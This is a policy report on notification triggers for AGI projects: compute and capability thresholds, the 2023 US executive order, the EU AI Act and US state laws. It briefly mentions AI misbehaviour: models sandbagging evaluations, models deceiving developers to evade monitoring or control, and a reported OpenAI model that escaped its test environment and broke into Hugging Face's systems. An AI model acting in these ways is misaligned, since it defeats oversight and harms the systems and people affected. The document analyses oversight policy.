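# Capability thresholds that would require an AGI project to notify the public

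## What a notification trigger has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. An AGI project is any company, state programme or joint effort that is trying to build it. A notification trigger is a rule that requires such a project to tell a named audience, by a deadline, when a specified measurement or event occurs. Other industries have long had rules of a similar form. US banks, for instance, face closer supervision once their assets reach $250 billion. Triggers are harder to write for AI because people disagree about what to measure, and a company can have a model for weeks before any outsider knows about it.

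### How developers build a model, and who uses it first

Developers build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous collection of text, and often images and audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants at this stage, among other things. Measuring a model's capabilities right after pretraining therefore misses whatever reinforcement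 learning adds later. This omission has become large because recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

Developers rely on benchmarks to judge the finished model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes it easy to compare different models. It is also easy to read too much into the scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real work. Many tests are out of date or cover a narrow range of tasks, and some models' training data included the test questions.

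Developers usually put a working model to use inside the company first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Companies do this partly because staff need time to test the model and fix its faults, and partly to gain an advantage. A model that can do the work of AI researchers is very valuable to a company that is short of them, and more valuable while competitors lack such a model. Stix and colleagues expect some of the best systems to remain internal for as long as they are in use.

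The period of internal use before release varies. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For GPT-5, they could establish only that outside testers had access for three weeks before launch. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a released model generates user complaints, press coverage and independent analysis, whereas internal use gives outsiders no signals at all.

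### Reasons for public notice, and its costs

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, argued in 2025 that a powerful model can do harm before its release, because thieves may steal it, staff may misuse it, or it may act on goals that nobody intended. People outside the company bear part of that risk without having agreed to it, so METR concludes that the public should know what precautions the company takes and that independent experts should examine them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that scientists outside the companies stand to lose as much as anyone from a catastrophe but gain far less from speed, so they would probably weigh speed against risk differently.

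Notice also gives the public and governments time to prepare. METR's example is an image generator that can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who know that such a model exists can be more skeptical of photographs, which makes them harder to fool. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for mandatory capability reporting because a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

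Stix and colleagues also warn that if AI began to improve AI research quickly inside one company, that company could gain, unnoticed by outsiders, enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions. Of the three arguments, this one bears most directly on AGI projects and is also the most speculative. The worry would apply even to a project whose model behaved well, if the project had a long secret lead.

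But public notice also helps rivals. According to Cotra, companies learn about each other's work mainly through publication, because sharing technical details privately is socially and legally awkward. Cotra counts this as a benefit when the information concerns safety practices, but it can be harmful when the information concerns capabilities. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a disclosure could reveal a new pretraining run long before release, and that rivals who saw a company shift computing power towards internal research might feel compelled to do the same. METR also concedes that secrecy about a model gives it some protection against theft.

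The remaining drawbacks are public alarm and the effort that testing takes. An announcement can frighten people about a capability they can do nothing about yet, and people can stop paying attention if announcements are repeated. The more demanding tests need skilled staff and a lot of computing power. Charnock and colleagues think that publishing summaries and giving regulators fuller reports would deal with most of these problems. They also note a problem that is harder to solve, which is that a company required to publish its findings has a reason to test less thoroughly.

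### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a rule applies when an independent tester finds that a model in internal use scores 120 or more on a named index. The project must then tell the regulator within 14 days and the public within 60, giving the score and the model's current uses. This rule specifies what is measured, the threshold value, when the measurement happens, who makes it, who must be told, by when, and what the notice must contain. Real rules often leave one or more of these unspecified.

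*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible quantities into four families: properties of the developer (such as headcount), costs (such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training), properties of the model (such as benchmark scores), and impact (such as the number of users). Impact is nearly useless for a model that nobody outside the developer has seen, because it has no outside users. Headcount is also a poor indicator, since small companies have built some very capable models. That leaves costs and capabilities. Compute is easier to count than capabilities but less closely related to what people worry about.

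A threshold can be defined in words instead of a number. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines that level as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing the model at every stage. A verbal threshold describes the danger closely but leaves room for argument over whether a model has reached it. A number alone does not settle that question either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Anthropic with a fairly precise figure for one of its thresholds on automated AI research, but marks the company down for not indicating how it would measure it.

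A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can run most capability tests only once there is a model to test, and even then the right moment is unclear. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The start of internal deployment seems a natural point for a test, but the results may soon be out of date. Kwon and Casper argue that internal models have no release dates to force a pause. Engineers keep training them and connecting them to new tools, so the system in use in March may differ a good deal from the one tested in January. The usual answer is to add a fixed deadline. Charnock and colleagues propose a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, though they leave the definition of "significant change" to future work.

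A trigger has to specify who measures the model's capabilities, because the project knows the most about the model but also has the strongest interest in the result. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a policy may fail if the regulated company alone decides whether it is in scope, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. An outside tester helps if it has enough access and time for proper elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do.

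Deciding when a notification deadline should start is harder than deciding how long it should be. The EU's AI Act gives developers two weeks, and Delaney and colleagues likewise suggest 14 days when a change has undermined the developer's earlier argument that internal use is safe. But evidence of a capability can build gradually. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach the Critical level, and confirmed it only after gathering more evidence. If the deadline runs from confirmation, developers have an incentive to investigate slowly, but if it runs from first suspicion, they may issue notices that they later have to withdraw.

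The notice can range from one sentence ("a model has passed the threshold") to a report with scores, test methods and a list of uses. A short notice keeps more details confidential but leaves outsiders little to check.

### Telling a regulator and telling the public

A regulator can receive confidential detail, ask follow-up questions and, where the law allows, order a company to stop. The public can't do these things, but it includes the independent scientists, journalists and legislators on whom the arguments about scrutiny and preparation depend. Delaney and colleagues would send the regulator a report as complete as reasonably possible and give the public a redacted summary. Material on insider threats would go in a confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use it as a guide. The two notices can go out on different days. METR compares this to software flaws, which responsible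 researchers disclose without announcing them immediately.

If the concern is concentrated power, notifying a regulator is no substitute for notifying the public, especially when the state runs the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a reporting system for an AGI project under the direct control of the US government. Technical teams would report roughly every quarter, each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed any of a list of capabilities. The reports would go to the project's board, auditors and risk monitors, and to nominated officials in the executive branch, so the system could work as designed without the public being told anything.

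### Level, change and rate triggers

A level trigger fires when a model passes a fixed value. A change trigger fires when a new model beats the previous best by a set margin, and a rate trigger fires when progress over time exceeds its past trend by a set factor. For example, suppose a project's four successive models, finished at equal intervals, score 100, 104, 108 and 118 on an invented index. The level is set at 120, the margin at 8 points, and the rate at twice the trend, which is 4 points per interval based on the first two gains. The fourth model would fire the change and rate triggers but not the level trigger.

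| Score | Gain | Level: 120 | Change: 8 points | Rate: twice the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | silent | – | – |
| 104 | 4 | silent | silent | no trend yet |
| 108 | 4 | silent | silent | silent |
| 118 | 10 | silent | fires | fires |

The level trigger misses the one event in the series that an outsider would want to know about. If the next model scores 121, a gain of 3 points, the level trigger fires and the other two do not.

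The change and rate triggers give the same result here only because the intervals are equal. If the project had taken two and a half intervals to get from 108 to 118, its progress would have been 4 points per interval, which is on trend, and only the change trigger would have fired. If it had instead tested an intermediate version at 113, halfway through the last interval, the single gain of 10 would have become two gains of 5. The change trigger would then never have fired, although the rate trigger still would have. Comparing each version with the best *released* model would close that loophole, and would also track the gap between what the project has and what the public has seen.

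A rate trigger can become harder to set off after a large jump in capability. Suppose it fires when a model gains at least twice the average, and a model has just gained 10 points. If the project then recalculates the average and it rises to 6 points, the next model must gain 12, so another gain of 10 would not require notice. The choice of multiple and measure also matters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. A trigger set at twice the trend would have narrowly failed to fire. On METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, the speed-up was 40% and came in October. A trigger set at 1.5 times the trend would have fired on Epoch's index but not on METR's measure.

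Change and rate triggers also assume that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that any measure of AI capability has this property. If the invented index were rescaled without changing the order of the models, so that 118 became 114, the last gain would shrink to 6 points and neither trigger would fire. A level trigger would be unaffected, because it depends only on which models are above the line.

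### Missed jumps and false alarms

A trigger can fail by missing a jump in capability or by producing a false alarm, a notice when no jump has occurred. On the invented index, cutting the margin from 8 points to 4 means every new model requires a notice. Raising it to 12 removes the false alarms but misses the jump to 118. Unless the measurement changes, a project or regulator can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

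Measurement error makes the trade-off worse. Epoch AI scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, so a trigger with a 3-point margin on that index could fire because of noise alone. More careful testing narrows the range and reduces both errors, but it takes more time and computing.

The right balance between false alarms and missed warnings depends on who receives the notice. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the threshold for reporting a capability to sit well below the threshold at which the risk becomes unacceptable, which makes sense for experts who can easily dismiss a false alarm. But too many reports can overwhelm even experts. Bommasani and colleagues, writing about reports of AI accidents, caution that overly broad criteria in other fields have buried important reports among unimportant ones. The case for a higher threshold is stronger for notices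 to the public, which cannot easily tell a marginal case from a serious one.

### Gaming, ageing and rivals

Anyone designing a trigger has to consider whether the project can game it, whether it will become outdated, and what rivals will learn from the notice.

A project can game a trigger by splitting a large gain into small ones, testing an early version, or putting little effort into elicitation. It can also let test questions leak into the training data, which inflates scores and makes the next real jump look smaller. The model itself may also distort the results by deliberately underperforming on a test, known as "sandbagging". Delaney and colleagues list this among the things a developer must rule out before claiming that a model lacks a capability.

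Thresholds become outdated partly because a fixed value that only the best model passes this year may catch dozens next year. Sometimes the metric itself stops working. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that lawmakers provide for replacing the metric as well as updating the number.

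A recent case shows how much a company may withhold to avoid helping rivals. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the testers a high level of access and kept the right to redact non-public information. METR was able to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

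## Training compute: the 2023 US order and the EU AI Act

The first governments to require notice from AI developers based the duty on training compute. A US presidential order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, set it at 10^25. Both required developers to notify a government body when a model's training compute exceeded the threshold.

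### Counting the operations

A language model contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

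training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Training it on another 400 billion tokens would exceed the threshold. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula includes only those active parameters.

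An auditor can check the declared total against the hardware. Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of capacity. They perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and finish this run in about 28 days. If the developer's logs show the chips running for three months, the declared total is probably wrong.

Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer can estimate compute before training starts and nobody has to test the model, so weak elicitation and sandbagging can't distort the figure. In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts about 98 statements on thresholds (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Supporters of compute thresholds said compute is easy to measure and outsiders can verify it. Others objected that developers could game the thresholds and that the thresholds could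 quickly stop working.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register) on 30 October 2023. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies working on "dual-use foundation models". It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

The order defined these models mainly by what they could do. They had to be general-purpose, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, or be easy to modify so that they would. The examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Nobody can apply this definition to a model that does not exist yet, so the order used compute as a stand-in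 until the Commerce Department worked out something better, and required the department to update the conditions regularly. Until then, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Specialised biology models are far smaller than general language models, so they would hardly ever have reached the higher threshold.

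Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it from attack, and who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters). They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Because the duty covered planned training, the government could in principle have learned of a model before it existed. The order required this information "on an ongoing basis" and did not set a fixed number of days for companies to report after crossing the threshold.

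A second trigger required anyone who acquired or built a large enough computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The cut-off was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre with very fast internal connections. A cluster of that size, working at 40% of its capacity, would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Better algorithms weaken this trigger less than the one for models, because a company had to report a large cluster even if every model it trained stayed below 10^26 operations.

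All of these reports went to the federal government, and the reporting section gave the public no right to see them. This would have kept the information from rivals, but also from independent scientists and journalists who might have used it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed detailed rules in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* and invited comments on them.

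President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued, through Executive Order 14148 (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). California later put the order's 10^26 threshold into state law. A 2026 federal order, Executive Order 14409, instead calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which systems count as covered frontier models based on their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Testing capabilities measures the danger more directly than counting training operations. But if the tests are secret, outsiders can't tell how near a model is to the threshold or whether the threshold is sensible.

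### The EU presumption of systemic risk

Article 51 of the AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. According to a guide for companies by Tech Jacks Solutions, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold presents "systemic risk", meaning roughly that its capabilities are strong enough to do harm on a large scale. Developers of such models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents to the European Commission, and protect the models from theft and misuse (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025).

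Article 52, in the provisional wording that Algolia's *AI Act* reproduces, requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known" that it will. The two weeks can therefore start during training, or even at the planning stage. The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition.

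The developer can contest the presumption by arguing in the same notice that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risk, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as presenting systemic risk when nobody has notified it, even if the model is below the threshold, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider a designation, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

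Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, without a new law. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while respecting trade secrets. On paper, the EU threshold therefore leads to public notice, though indirectly and with no deadline for publication.

The EU AI Act's duties may not apply to a model that stays inside a company. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. An article on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that this leaves a structural gap, because the duties depend on a developer placing its model on the market. Its example is an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI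 was still testing that model internally, so it is debatable whether the duties applied.

The two-week rule, however, can bind a developer before training ends. The provisions are easiest to reconcile for a company that intends to sell its model in Europe, because it can foresee both the compute and the sale. But a project that meant to keep its best model for its own researchers could argue that it owed no notice, even if it used far more than 10^25 FLOP in training, and for an AGI project this gap is more serious than any error in the compute threshold.

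### What Europe had published by late 2026

Developers' duties under these articles began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. 虎嗅网 reports that they went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other developers, but the Commission did not publish the full list.

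The list of models is just as hard to find. In early December 2026, an ordinary web search turns up neither a published list under Article 52 nor a count of the models that developers have notified the Commission about. One or both may exist, but anything so hard to find gives the public little warning. The Commission also would not comment when journalists asked in September which versions of the leading models were available in the EU (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

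Both regimes fall short of what most of the surveyed experts wanted. Schuett and colleagues found that most participants thought a company should disclose publicly when it exceeds any threshold and also inform those most concerned. Fewer than half of the invited experts took part, and the questionnaire may have biased them towards favouring thresholds. Even so, the result is some evidence that specialists do not think a confidential report is enough.

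A published list would do developers little harm if it contained only names. Rivals would learn that a model had used more than 10^25 operations, which they would probably have assumed of any leading system. The timing could reveal more, because if a model were listed while still in training, rivals would know that a large run was under way. Charnock and colleagues worry about this kind of leak.

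The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the law will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's continually updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes delays to the rules for high-risk systems and a ban on AI that produces child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but no change to the compute threshold. The Commission's research centre has published six reports bearing on how the Act regulates general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, so how to classify these models is at least under study.

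### The effect of better algorithms

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The statement, also reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), covers some models that were the most capable of their day. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. If the 2023 order had still been in force with its original threshold, a company could have released a new frontier model without reporting it. Under the cluster rule, the government would still have learned that Anthropic or its suppliers had very large data centres, but not how good the models were.

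Kaplan's explanation is that most of the recent growth in capability has come from algorithmic progress. Researchers find better model designs, training methods and data, so the same amount of computing produces a stronger model. This was publicly known when lawmakers chose their thresholds. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) had already found that the computing needed to train models for widely studied tasks was falling exponentially, and had urged researchers to track the trend.

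*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. It combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. To separate the effect of extra compute from that of better methods, it measures how much the score rose with compute in three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes. Among frontier models, better methods alone added about 0.3 points a year, which is equivalent to cutting the compute needed for a given score by a factor of about six each year.

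After two years at that rate, the same ability needs 1/36 of the compute. Matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP would then take about 2.8 × 10^24, below even the EU threshold. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* gave an older estimate of threefold a year. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters. Its fourfold and twentyfold rows use the rates that Ho and colleagues estimated from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families separately.

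| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years to equal a 10^26 model | Time until the equal needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 4× | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20× | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends on three families of four models each, and the full range across them is from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one, because they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that this assumption may be wrong because many improvements help little in small runs but a great deal in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, one design saves about 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes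 training four times as efficient at 10^25. If many methods behave like this, a small project can't simply apply the frontier's latest savings to a run a hundredth of the size. The bottom row of the table would then be much too pessimistic, though even in the top row, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train comes within reach of the EU threshold in about two years.

By the same study's estimate, the capability of the best models had been rising by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods account for about 0.3 points of that, so on the central estimate more than half of each year's progress would have happened with no increase in compute. A trigger based on the number of operations would miss that progress, as well as a sudden improvement from one very good idea.

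Falling hardware prices have the opposite effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. More developers can therefore afford to reach 10^25 operations, including some with unremarkable models. So a fixed threshold misses some strong models and catches a growing number of weaker ones. The same paper concludes that detecting training up to a given capability requires monitoring more and more computing over time, or monitoring a great deal of it from the start.

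### Ways to stay under the threshold

A developer could also stay under the threshold on purpose, most easily by counting compute selectively. In reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of attempted answers, and many developers also train on synthetic data (text written by another model). Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the 200-billion-parameter model described earlier generated 4 trillion tokens of attempted answers, that would add 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and bring its total to 1.12 × 10^25. Its developer would have to notify the Commission only if the compute used to generate those answers counts.

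The US order had no rule for adding up compute across stages of training. Its reporting section covered only the computing power used to train a model. The AI Act is stricter because its threshold applies to the cumulative total. Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, that total includes compute used for all work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A developer could not reasonably leave out reinforcement learning under that definition, or split a run into two halves of 9 × 10^24 operations and call the second half a new model. The Commission added guidelines in July 2025 to help developers apply the rules.

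Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher", is harder to deal with because the student can become much better than its own training compute would suggest. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason. Recital 111 includes the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, but it does not mention the compute used to train the teacher, which is most of the total. This loophole is less useful to a leading AGI project than to one that is catching up. If the teacher is the project's own model, that model would usually have crossed the threshold first. If the teacher belongs to a rival, the student is unlikely to be far ahead of what the rival already has.

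Neither the US order nor the EU AI Act counts the computing used to run a model after training. A company can run its model a hundred times as long on each problem, and get better answers, without changing the training total. Counting this computing would create another problem, because the total would then depend on how many people used the model and how hard their questions were.

Even an honest total is difficult to check from outside. Kaplan said that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had usually been too high. Vladimir Nesov, a frequent writer on the subject, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. To fit the new information, Nesov, in the replies to backslashN, halved the assumed number of chips, changed the assumptions about how busy they were and how much data each parameter received, and reconsidered the precision of the arithmetic.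 Chips can perform several times as many operations in a month at low precision, and the US order counted every operation equally, whatever its precision. The experts who called compute verifiable were right only if the verifier can see the developer's records.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this, because their case only requires compute to be an easy way to pick out the few models worth examining from thousands of others, not a measure of danger. A university group training a model at 10^22 FLOP has no forms to fill in and no tests to pay for. A company planning a run at 10^26 has to identify itself, and the regulator can then ask about capabilities. Experts in the survey were divided on compute, but they widely agreed that it should not be used alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable. That view is compatible with using compute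 to decide which models to examine further.

There is also good evidence that compute still matters. For models with the same training recipe, capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" in AI research. Kaplan's statement also covered most of the 2026 models, but not all. Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10^26. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 and later methods save a factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26. backslashN is more pessimistic and concludes that small, unmonitored clusters will soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they aren't already. Nesov and backslashN disagree over how much compute dangerous capabilities need, and no published figure settles that.

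Another advantage of the EU version is that a developer can contest a false alarm and the Commission can designate a model that the threshold missed. But the Commission can only designate a model it has heard of. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that would have to evaluate such models had 36 staff in July 2026.

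A compute threshold is therefore defensible as a filter for the regulator if someone keeps it low enough, but it is much less useful to the public. A company whose models all exceed 10^25 FLOP has to send the same notice for a routine update as for a breakthrough, and the count of operations does not distinguish them. Lowering the threshold does not solve this problem. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the Commission would have to cut its threshold to about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP after two years to keep catching the abilities that took 10^25 at the start. At that level it would also receive notices about many models that were built with older methods and were years behind the frontier.

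## US state laws and the White House accord: duties tied to release, calendar and incidents

California, New York and Illinois use training compute only to decide which companies their AI laws cover. What those companies must report, and when, depends on a model's release, a calendar date or a dangerous incident. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the three laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the laws requires a notice just because an unreleased model becomes more capable.

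### Who the state laws cover

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted a similar law later in 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

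The definitions in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follow California's. A "frontier developer" has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers.

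The revenue test exempts startups, but it could also exempt a serious AGI project. A company that had raised billions from investors but had no revenue would not count as large, however capable its model was. The New York and Illinois laws would probably not cover a government-run project either, because they define a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body.

The compute test has the same gap as the 2023 federal order. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold, so these laws would not require a company to report when it released a similar model.

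### What companies must publish

Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases in which the model does so by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

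The framework must cover the capability thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous models, and how it reviews the risks before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. In Illinois these duties start only in 2028.

A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

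"Deploy" here means making the model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. A company can therefore use a model internally indefinitely, and have outside experts test it, without publishing a report. The company's own framework also explains when it considers a model "substantially modified", so the company has considerable influence over which updates need a report.

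None of the laws requires a company to announce that a model has passed a threshold in its framework. But a large developer must follow its own framework or risk a fine, so the state could enforce a promise in the framework to tell the public when a model passes a threshold. The company could later withdraw that promise by publishing the change and its reasons.

### Incident reports

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. This leaves less room to delay the report by investigating slowly. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

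Most of the definition of a critical safety incident concerns actual harm, such as a death resulting from stolen model weights or from losing control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An internal model could meet that condition, but only by misbehaving, so a very capable model that followed every instruction would never trigger a report.

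Even a serious event may not qualify under SB 53. For example, nobody is known to have died when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would probably count only if the damage reached catastrophic scale or the model had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
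| Who can replace the three-month schedule | Developer | Developer, with the office's agreement | Developer, with the agency's agreement |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois audit gives outsiders some check on a company's claims. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and can see unredacted versions of its published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law, including its rules on internal use, but does not have to measure what the company's models can do.

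### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 comes closest to covering unreleased models in its rule on internal use. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York and Illinois copied the rule. In California, the developer can choose the other schedule itself and only has to inform the office in writing.

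SB 53 requires a company to summarise the assessments it has made, but does not prescribe which tests to run, how often to run them or which scores to include. If a model suddenly became much better at AI research, and the company concluded that this created no risk of mass casualties, huge damage or loss of control, the summary might omit the improvement. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

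California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict these internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The clause that lets the office forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government does not mention the summaries. New York's office may share them with other government bodies. All three states exempt the summaries from public records requests, so independent scientists and journalists who might question a company's reasoning never see it. California's legislature defended restricting access by arguing that disclosure could threaten public safety.

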